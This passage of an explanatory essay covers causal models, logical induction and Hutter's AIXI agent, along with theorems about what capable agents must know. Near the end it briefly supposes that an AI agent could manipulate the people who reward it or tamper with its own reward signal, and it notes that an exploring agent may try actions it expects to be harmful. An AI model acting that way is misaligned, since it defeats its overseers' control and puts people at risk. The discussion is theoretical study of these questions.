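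However, a graph makes a claim about the world that an experiment can test. Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* points out that randomized trials can estimate the probabilities at the second layer. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who exercises, and nine of the first ten people assigned to exercise feel well. This result is about 40 times as likely if exercise causes well-being as on either of the other two explanations:

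(0.9^9 × 0.1) / 0.5^10 ≈ 40

Another experiment could distinguish the remaining two models by making people feel well and counting how many then exercised. No comparable experiment can test a whole prior, and on the subjective view there is no fact about which prior is correct.

This difference makes the sceptic's comparison less exact than it sounds, but it doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Someone who started at a million to one against exercise would still be at about 25,000 to one after those ten people, so the prior over graphs still matters. The experiment also relies on the causal assumption that the coin affects how people feel only by making them exercise. If people feel proud of having been picked, the experimenters will overestimate the effect. Most people would accept assumptions like this much more readily than an assumption about the whole graph, which is why trials are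 so useful.

Someone who can act on the world can therefore learn a lot about causes. The theory of causal models doesn't contain that information, but it gives them a way to use it.

### Pearl's case for causal reasoning in AI

Pearl believes that machines need causal reasoning to reach human-level intelligence. A system that learns only which things occur together can predict what it will see, but it can't work out the consequences of doing something new or explain why something happened. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered impossible for such systems but that researchers had accomplished with causal models. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he expected causal reasoning to give machines human-level intelligence, better communication with people, and perhaps free will.

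That sounds close to the view the sceptic was mocking. But Pearl later told the statistician's magazine Amstat News (2023) that "causal reasoning is not all you need for human-like AI". He said vision and language are also necessary and described causal inference as "one little corner". He considers causal reasoning indispensable, which the sceptic never denied.

### Theorems about capable agents

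A causal model may not be indispensable, since many AI systems do well without anyone having given them one. To investigate this, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked in *Robust agents learn causal world models* what must be true of any agent that copes with changes in its environment, however it was built.

Their agent makes a decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. Its *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. They made three main assumptions:

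- The decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a program labels a picture.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is always best.
- The agent keeps its regret low under a very large set of changes, which includes interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of these. It is told which change has occurred, but it can't practise afterwards.

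They proved that, for almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policy. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction gives the exact graph and probabilities for everything that affects its success. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are roughly proportional to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret policy for each change.

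The proof relies on finding mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether a person feels well. We tell it that we will make the person feel unwell with probability q, and otherwise make them exercise. If exercise causes well-being, the chance that the person feels well is 0.9 × (1 − q), so an optimal agent guesses "well" until q reaches 4/9. If exercise has no effect, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − q), and the agent guesses "unwell" as soon as q is above zero. The value of q at which it switches therefore reveals what it would expect exercise to do. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to recover the whole model, including variables the agent never observes.

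They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If she can still make good decisions without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The same would hold for a medical AI that could replace her.

This is good evidence for Pearl's claim, but only for an agent that makes good decisions after an extraordinarily wide range of interventions. No doctor does so after every possible intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned less of the model. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, but they didn't prove that.

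The theorem is also compatible with Cartwright's slogan. A complete list of the best decisions after every intervention is already information about interventions, so the causal model comes out of the agent's policy because causal information went in. Richens and Everitt conclude that if an agent's training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't achieve the low regret that the theorem assumes. Rewarding the agent for coping with change encourages it to learn about causes but doesn't provide the necessary data.

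In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related theorem about agents that pursue long-term goals. Here the agent's actions do change the environment, which has finitely many states. The agent sees the state fully, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal can be a series of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such series. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. One can then calculate from its choices the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

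√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent usually picks the likelier one. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate of P is off by at most 11 percentage points for n = 50 and about 1 point for n = 5,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent lets us estimate P to within about 3 points at n = 5,000. By contrast, agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model. Richens and colleagues built such an agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are.

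They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate in the formula. The theorem covers only fully observed environments, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction.

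An agent can model what each of its actions leads to without having a full causal model. If X and Y change at the same moment, the agent can know exactly how its actions affect the pair without knowing which of the two affects the other. Richens and colleagues point out that this knowledge is enough for pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. The agent needs to know which variable affects the other when the environment changes, for instance because somebody has fixed X in place.

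Both theorems establish a necessary condition. A good surgeon must know anatomy, but that knowledge isn't enough to make someone a surgeon. The theorems imply that a sufficiently capable agent has acquired a model, but they don't show how to build the agent or where it should get the data. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, only that the agent's policy contains the information.

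### Causal reasoning in language models

Language models learn mostly from text. Richens and Everitt noted that by 2024 these models were getting top scores on tests of causal reasoning, while researchers disagreed about whether they were really reasoning. A model might know that aspirin relieves headaches because it has read this thousands of times.

Newer tests are designed to make this kind of recall less useful. *METER* (2026) has 4,145 items, each with one passage and questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Because the levels share a passage, differences between their scores can't be due to topic. At the first level, the model has to identify causes described in the passage. At the second, it has to infer what a new event would change, such as that a procedure to open an artery would clear a blockage and so restore blood flow. At the third, it has to reason about what would have happened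 if a past event had been different.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models with strong results on reasoning benchmarks are still brittle on counterfactual questions. Writing enough of these questions with correct answers takes a lot of work, so the paper introduces double counterfactual consistency, a check that needs no answer key. It tests whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict a counterfactual. Using the check to reject some of a model's answers improved performance on reasoning tasks across several families of models, without further training. This suggests that the models had some ability they weren't using reliably. The check can miss errors, though, because a model can be consistently wrong.

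These tests mostly measure whether a model can use causal information, not whether it can discover any. *METER*, for instance, supplies the causal information in the passage. A model with a perfect score would have mastered something like the calculus but would still need someone else to provide the graph.

In 2023 Pearl told Amstat News that one can learn a lot about causes from books, but that humans differ from language models because they are born with a causal template, which they update. A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion of his views, argued that a language model might reason about causes without having done any experiments during training, because people learn about causes by trying things, and a model that imitates their writing picks up their decisions along with their knowledge.

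By February 2026 Pearl sounded more pessimistic. According to a post quoted in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), he argued that language models have mathematical limitations that making them larger won't overcome. The post's example is hospital data on the effects of treatments. Language models are never given the data itself, only what doctors have written about it, and the doctors already had a mental model of how the disease and its treatment work.

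The hierarchy theorem supports part of this. Training a larger model on the same passive records of exercise and well-being would not help determine which causes which. But the theorem doesn't apply in the same way to text, because text includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of what they did. The doctors' interpretations may be wrong, but they contain causal claims, which raw records lack unless they come from a trial. By Cartwright's standard, a model trained only on the interpretations could contain more causal information than one trained only on the records.

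## Does a theory of logical uncertainty supply its own content?

Neither side of the 2014 forum exchange had a theory of logical uncertainty to cite, so both were guessing what one would contain. Two and a half years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a detailed theory in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes an algorithm that assigns credences to every sentence of a formal language and improves them as it runs.

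### Why coherence requires knowing every theorem

If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, just as they imply that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must find a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it, and so must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give a credence of 0 to the claim that it is.

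Betting leads to the same demand. Suppose someone charges ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, and the digit is 7. The seller loses 90 cents in every possible case, so a bookie who has done the calculation has a Dutch book. By this standard, anybody who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational. Philosophers call the ability to see every consequence of one's beliefs *logical omniscience*.

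Mathematicians can reason under logical uncertainty without a theory of it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a large number N that nobody has tested for divisibility. A reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1/ln N, the density of primes around N, even though N is either prime or not.

The logician Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what coherence means for credences in sentences. In Yuan's version, there are three conditions:

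- A tautology has credence 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same credence.
- The credence in A equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B".

Suppose someone also gives credence 1 to every sentence that follows from some axioms. Their credences are coherent if and only if they come from a probability distribution over the *models* of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms are true. This person can be uncertain only about what the axioms leave open. If the axioms are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, the person can't doubt any digit of pi. But they can doubt whether the axioms are consistent, because the axioms, if consistent, don't settle that question. As with the urn, coherence allows any distribution over the models.

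A weaker rule could require credences to respect an implication only after somebody has proved it, but it wouldn't determine what to believe before the proof, which is when logical uncertainty matters.

No theory of logical uncertainty can have every property one might want. Gaifman thought that someone who checks more and more cases of a true generalization about numbers should approach certainty that it holds for all of them. No computable method can meet this requirement and also have credences that become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and coherence and gave up Gaifman's requirement.

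### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats credences as prices. On day n, a share in a sentence costs P_n(sentence) dollars and is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A theorem-prover supplies the market with a growing list of proven sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. Computer programs called *traders* buy and sell shares. A trader may use any strategy it can write down in *polynomial time*, which means its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

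Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on day n under every labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the proofs so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that its possible losses are limited and its possible winnings are unlimited. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

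A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever fails the criterion, because a trader that buys one share a day loses at most 50 cents for each day before the proof arrives, then gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit without holding a share in a proven sentence. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of them is true under every remaining labelling, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader makes this profit without knowing what A and B mean.

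The criterion is a weaker version of the one Ramsey and de Finetti used. It requires only that no efficient algorithm can keep making money from a Dutch book, not that nobody could ever construct one.

### How to find the prices

The prices depend on what the traders do, and the traders can see the prices before they trade. This circularity can make a stable price impossible. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, the trader will trade at every price, so no price is stable. The theory therefore requires the size of each order to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

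Suppose that at price p one trader orders 3 × (0.9 − p) shares of a sentence and another orders 0.5 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 3.2 − 4p shares, which is zero when the price is 80 cents. At that price, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3.

With many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that don't change when it adds the number of shares ordered to each price and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At these prices, the only orders left are purchases at $1 and sales at $0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying possible prices one after another until the traders can't gain more than $2^(−n) between them on day n.

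There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget of b dollars, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then adds up the trades, weighting those of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and includes only the first n traders on day n.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1, because the daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1. The budgets also limit its members' total weighted losses to $2. Since those losses can offset at most $2 of weighted winnings, the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can't win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Every trader on the list therefore fails to exploit the market. But the limit for the twentieth trader with a budget of $1 is over $6 million. Like the loss bound for the universal prior, this guarantee depends heavily on the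 trader's starting weight.

### Betting on a digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theory to digits of pi that are easy to name but extremely hard to compute. The nth claim is that a certain digit is a 7, and the position of that digit grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n.

Suppose the price of the nth claim on day n keeps dropping below 9 cents. One trader buys a share when this happens, then waits for the theorem-prover to settle the claim before buying another. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its risk is bounded. If a tenth of its shares pay $1, it gains more than a cent per share on average, and its winnings grow without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can't keep dropping below 9 cents. For similar reasons, it can't keep rising above 11. In the long run, each new claim costs close to 10 cents until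 the theorem-prover computes the digit and the price moves to $0 or $1.

This argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a series of these digits in which 7 comes up more or less than a tenth of the time. That is plausible, but Yuan notes that mathematicians haven't even proved that all ten digits are equally common in pi. The theorem shows that the prices will match a stable frequency if there is one.

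### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs of the other main theorems also work by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

In the limit, the prices are coherent, meaning that they satisfy Gaifman's conditions. The price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of any sentence that the axioms don't decide converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

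**Learning ahead of proof.** Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms can prove this for any particular input, by running the program, but not in general. As n grows, the price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even if the run won't finish for another million years. The sum of the prices of the three separate outputs also approaches $1, well before anyone knows which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

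If the market keeps pricing claims at around 80 cents, and the proportion of them that are true settles down, it settles at around 80%. This property is called calibration, and it can fail if the proportion never settles. Suppose claims come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each batch are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of pi. The right price for each claim is 50 cents, but after a large batch turns out true, most of the claims so far will have been true. Even when the proportion doesn't settle, the market has no bias on claims whose predecessors an efficient algorithm can check before the next one comes up.

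Self-trust means, roughly, that the market's present price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least about p. Today's price also matches today's expectation of tomorrow's price. Gödel's theorem prevents formal systems from having comparable self-trust in their own proofs. The continuity requirement helps avoid paradoxes of self-reference. For sentences that are true if and only if their own price on a certain day is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

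### What the theory leaves open

The criterion allows many different inductors. Somebody has to put the algorithm's traders in order, and that order determines their weights. In the two-trader example, giving both traders the same weight would move the price from 80 cents to 70. In a LessWrong discussion, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy described the weights as a kind of "prior" over traders, though not a real one, because several traders can each be right about a different part of the same problem. She added that more than one set of prices may balance the traders' buy and sell orders, so the algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them.

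The axioms also come from outside. The market learns arithmetic if the theorem-prover uses Peano arithmetic, or set theory if it uses the axioms of set theory. Howson said logic works this way, with the user supplying the premises.

A more serious gap is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if you set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, and the same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't help someone who needs an answer by day 23. The algorithm does produce definite prices on that day, but they depend on the order of the traders.

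There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule took any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, and gave a day by which the sentence's price would be above the threshold for good if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold that the price is below on or after the day the rule gives. One search would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no such rule exists.

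### The limiting prices and the universal prior

A logical inductor can also learn about the physical world. If its language includes symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, where b₁ stands for "the first ball is white", and the axioms don't constrain them, then the final prices are a prior over sequences of colours. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this prior dominates the universal prior.

The reverse is false. If the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, an infinite sequence of 1s and 0s can label each one true or false. The final prices give positive probability to the set of sequences consistent with Peano arithmetic. The universal prior gives that set probability zero, because otherwise a program fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which is impossible.

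The logical induction criterion doesn't pick out one correct prior, because it doesn't distinguish "white" from "blite". Suppose an inductor's final prices make a white tenth ball likely after nine white ones. Now suppose we swap "b₁₀" with "not b₁₀" throughout the language, and do the same for every later ball. If a trader could exploit the new market, another could exploit the old one by translating the first trader's orders, which takes hardly any time. The new market is therefore also a logical inductor, but it makes a black tenth ball likely after nine white ones.

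### Why not use the universal prior for logic?

A simpler idea is to apply the universal prior directly to mathematics. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) suggested treating the truth values of mathematical sentences as a string of bits and updating the prior on each bit when a proof settles it. The post claimed that the prior would quickly learn every computable regularity among the bits, and would therefore predict the truth values of many sentences long before they were proved or disproved.

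Kosoy asked for a citation. A 2011 result covered a simpler case, in which some bits of a sequence follow a rule and the predictor reads all the bits in order, but she knew of no result for general relationships between bits. cousin_it agreed, retracted the claim, and gave a counterexample to the intuition behind it. In the counterexample, the prior is divided equally between two hypotheses. The first says that all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random, and the second says that all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even ones are random. If every observed bit is 0, the claim "all even bits are 0" starts with a credence of 1/2 and no bit ever contradicts it, yet its credence alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, because each odd-numbered zero favors the second hypothesis and each even-numbered zero favors the first.

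cousin_it doubted that the universal prior would fail in this way but couldn't prove it. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, replied that if the universal prior does avoid the problem, this is because of which hypotheses it contains and not because of how it combines them. He imagined a sequence in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Add a hypothesis that somehow has all the odd bits right but sometimes gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0. Each such forecast costs it a factor of 10 against a rival that is sure of the even bits. But if the rival is only guessing at the odd bits, four of them earn back a factor of 16. The bad hypothesis can therefore keep its influence and spoil the forecasts for the even bits forever.

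cousin_it objected that this is a complaint about Bayesian updating in general. Garrabrant accepted that, but only for cases in which the prior gives the truth a probability of zero. Those cases are unavoidable in mathematics, since no hypothesis that a computer can run predicts every theorem and non-theorem correctly. A Bayesian hypothesis has to forecast everything, and its good forecasts can pay for its bad ones. A trader can bet only on the even bits. If the market misprices them, that trader profits however badly everyone does on the odd bits.

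Wei Dai raised a separate difficulty. A short program could search all proofs up to some enormous length and print the results, tossing a coin for any sentence it couldn't settle. It would fit the data perfectly, so the universal prior would rely on such programs, which are useless to anyone who can't run the search. cousin_it suggested a prior that also penalizes slow programs.

### Marking the predictions of 2014

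The sceptic's first prediction was that a theory of logical uncertainty would resemble the core of probability theory and leave a lot to fill in, and this was largely right. The logical induction criterion is a relaxed Dutch book condition, a logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, and users must supply the axioms and the order of the traders. But the theory has more content than the core. The coin-flip reasoner, who never learns from experience, is coherent, but no logical inductor can end up with his prior, because it doesn't dominate the universal prior.

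The second prediction, that the theory would take too much computation to use, was also right. The algorithm is computable, unlike the universal prior, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their theory "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The third was that reasoners with limited time and memory would need a further theory. Logical induction limits the traders' running time, but the algorithm that sets the prices takes far longer than any trader and has no way to prioritize questions. Later researchers have worked on both problems.

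Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, some of which may depend on facts it can't compute, such as distant digits of pi. For each decision, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards. The theory replaces credences in all sentences with reward estimates for the decisions the agent faces, but its guarantees are again about the long run.

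*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, takes a different approach. It proposes looking for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats things as independent until an argument shows otherwise. For example, the estimated chance that N and N + 2 are both prime starts at 1/(ln N)². If someone points out that N + 2 is odd whenever N is odd, the estimate doubles. Considering divisibility by 3 then multiplies it by 3/4. The estimate is useful at every stage, which logical induction does not guarantee. But the paper left the existence of a good general estimator as an open problem, and no candidate it considered had all the desired properties.

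In 2025 the Center published a related conjecture about random circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. About 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a circuit to have no such input, unless its structure explained why. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such input has a short explanation that a single efficient algorithm can check, and that almost no random circuit has an explanation that passes the check. If true, the conjecture would support the hope that informal arguments can account for mathematical facts that have no short proof, but it would not by itself provide an estimator.

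The fourth prediction was that a multi-level picture of the world would need some further idea, comparable to causal models or to a particular prior. The defender has a better case here than the sceptic allowed. If physics is a computation, facts about a table are facts about the output of a very long computation. Logical inductors learn to predict such outputs without running the computation, and they learn how different series of claims about it constrain one another, which is close to what the defender hoped for. Evidently, a principled theory can also have properties it wasn't designed to have. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of seventeen desirable properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed.

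But somebody has to write the sentences about tables, which means defining a table in terms of atoms or at least naming the pattern to look for. None of the theorems describes how an inductor would pick out tables as worth naming. So the prediction that a further idea is necessary has not failed, though nobody has proved it.

A discussion under Yuan's post contains the most ambitious answer to this kind of doubt. The philosopher David Corfield observed that mathematicians rely on analogies between fields, often before anyone has a theory that connects them, and suspected that logical induction did little to explain this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop the theory, replied that some polynomial-time trader presumably uses whatever procedure mathematicians use to make creative leaps, so the market's prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements. If he is right,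 the same argument would cover any human skill that leads to correct predictions about mathematical sentences, including thinking about atoms and tables together.

The argument holds in the limit, but the algorithm ignores the kth trader until day k. If the list puts shorter programs first, and a mathematician's skill takes a million bits to write down, a trader with that skill comes around place 2^1,000,000. The theory also permits a list that puts this trader first, but whoever made that list would already need a program with the mathematician's skill.

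## Does a formal definition of ideal reasoning yield AGI?

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, whereas an AGI would also have to act. In 2000 Hutter combined the universal prior with a rule for choosing actions and named the resulting agent AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he called it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and wrote that he had "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions". If he was right, his definition contains everything AGI needs except computing power.

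### How AIXI chooses

Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would not solve AI by itself. A fast enough computer could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, because the rules define what a perfect move is. Nobody has defined perfect driving that way. He offered AIXI as a definition that would cover driving, chess and every other task.

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent performs an action a_k and receives a perception x_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. It tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle m. An agent that knew how likely each perception was after each action could find the best action by brute force. AIXI doesn't know this, so it uses a version of the universal prior instead:

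a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(x_k) … max(a_m) Σ(x_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes every program q that, in response to the agent's actions, would produce all the perceptions so far, followed by x_k to x_m. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The agent averages over what it might perceive, assumes it will choose the best action in each later cycle, and picks the action with the highest result.

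Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. One program is two bits shorter, so it has 80% of the weight. The left button gives a reward of 0.3 under both programs. The right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because right gives only 0.2 on average. With ten presses remaining, it tries right first and switches to left if it gets nothing. This plan gives a total reward of 4.16 on average, while always pressing left gives 3. AIXI therefore experiments when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by experimenting.

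AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also described AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must estimate how much reward it will get. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. Then, in each cycle, it runs them all and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

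This takes about t × 2^l steps per action. For l = 1,000, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, 2^l is more than 10^300. A computer that had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. The initial search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl is also guaranteed to match a program only if that program can justify its choices by proof, which a good program may be unable to do.

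Hutter reduced AI to computation only in the sense that a search through all possible proofs reduces mathematics to computation. For example, he says AIXI can easily read messages encrypted with RSA, because the public key determines the secret prime factors and his theory ignores the time needed to find them. Yudkowsky thought that much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in computing things efficiently, and that attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction were therefore a dead end.

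### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

Even with unlimited computation, we would still have to choose a universal machine, and that choice matters more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it forecast, so it can detect its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and may never learn that one it avoided was better.

Hutter knew that this made guarantees harder to prove. He imagined an environment that rewards only one secret action out of N. Each wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so any agent may fail N − 1 times. If the secret is 20 bits long, that is over a million failures, whereas the universal predictor's total loss on a 20-bit hypothesis is at most 20 bits. In another example, the agent's first action leads permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. Without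 advance information, no agent can be sure of choosing correctly. Hutter reasonably said nobody should blame AIXI for failing at what no agent could do. He said he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he had not proved it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can also fail at easy tasks. They start with any computable policy, such as "always press left", and any universal prior. They then construct a *dogmatic prior* by mixing two environments:

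- The ordinary environment behaves as the original prior predicts.
- The punishing environment behaves in the same way as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, all later rewards are 0.

The ordinary environment has weight ε/2 and the punishing one has weight 1/2, for a small ε. If ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the total weight. As long as the agent keeps pressing left, both environments predict the same perceptions, so its experience never changes that share.

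Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if right would give a reward of 1 forever in the ordinary environment, the agent values pressing it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 per cycle. Left gives 0.3, so the agent presses left forever, although with the earlier prior it would have tried right. It departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn ε or less.

The dogmatic prior is nearly harmless by the usual standards for prediction. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for ε = 0.01, the machine behind it needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. Using this machine would slightly weaken a predictor's guarantee, but it might prevent an agent from ever finding out what the right button does.

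The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance at predicting a sequence of bits. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the chosen policy is right a third of the time. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow this policy and average 1/3 per prediction, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. AIXI is vulnerable because it plans ahead. If it maximized only its next reward, the threat of permanent punishment would have no effect and it would predict well.

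### Is AIXI optimal in any other sense?

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose a rival policy does at least as well as always doing nothing in every environment, and better in at least one. In some history, the rival must act where the first policy does nothing. One can write a program for an environment that reproduces this history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing there and 0 forever if it acts. The rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any policy, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy that always does nothing.

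Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg had also proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent. If the two machines differ, its score can be almost as low as possible. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine that gives that policy nearly the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

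A defender will answer that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in hell, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. They consider permitting only machines that have short translations to and from some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

Making the agent explore more is a better remedy. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that sometimes explores when AIXI would not. Whatever universal machine it uses, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward approaches zero in every computable environment. However, the best achievable reward at each moment depends on what the agent has already done. An agent stuck in a pit where every action earns nothing has no shortfall, even if it could have avoided the pit. BayesExp must also try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.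 A sensible designer would forbid some of those experiments, and would need prior beliefs about the world to decide which.

### An agent inside its own world

The formula also places AIXI outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to somebody playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. A real AGI would be part of its environment, because it would run on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else.

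Bensinger argued in 2014 that this would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. He imagined AIXI dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI would compare the perceptions it might have afterwards, without considering that it might have none.

One reply is that AIXI's prior does include programs that get stuck and stop producing perceptions, which Leike and Hutter mention can be interpreted as the agent's death. Bensinger had anticipated this reply and argued that AIXI would give little weight to programs that stop when the anvil lands. Every program that fits AIXI's experience has kept running so far, and a program needs extra bits to specify that it will stop at that point.

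He may have exaggerated the danger in this case. An agent that has watched anvils smash other cameras may have found a short program for the physics, and that program could predict that an anvil will darken the agent's own camera and stop its rewards. The agent would then avoid the anvil without any concept of death. But the formula would still assume that AIXI goes on choosing the best action in every later cycle, whatever has happened to its hardware.

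Hutter had already discussed a more ordinary version of the problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, so it has no time to learn from the mistake. He concluded that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs either built-in abilities, "which may not be that rudimentary at all", or a protected childhood like a human's. So a physical agent needs a good prior for its particular world before it has collected the evidence.

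He also admitted that an intelligent agent might manipulate the people who reward it or interfere with its own reward signal. He expected AIXI not to interfere with the signal, for the same reason that most people avoid hard drugs, which is that the long-run consequences are catastrophic. But AIXI's sole goal is to maximize reward, so it would leave the signal alone only if it expected tampering to reduce its total reward.

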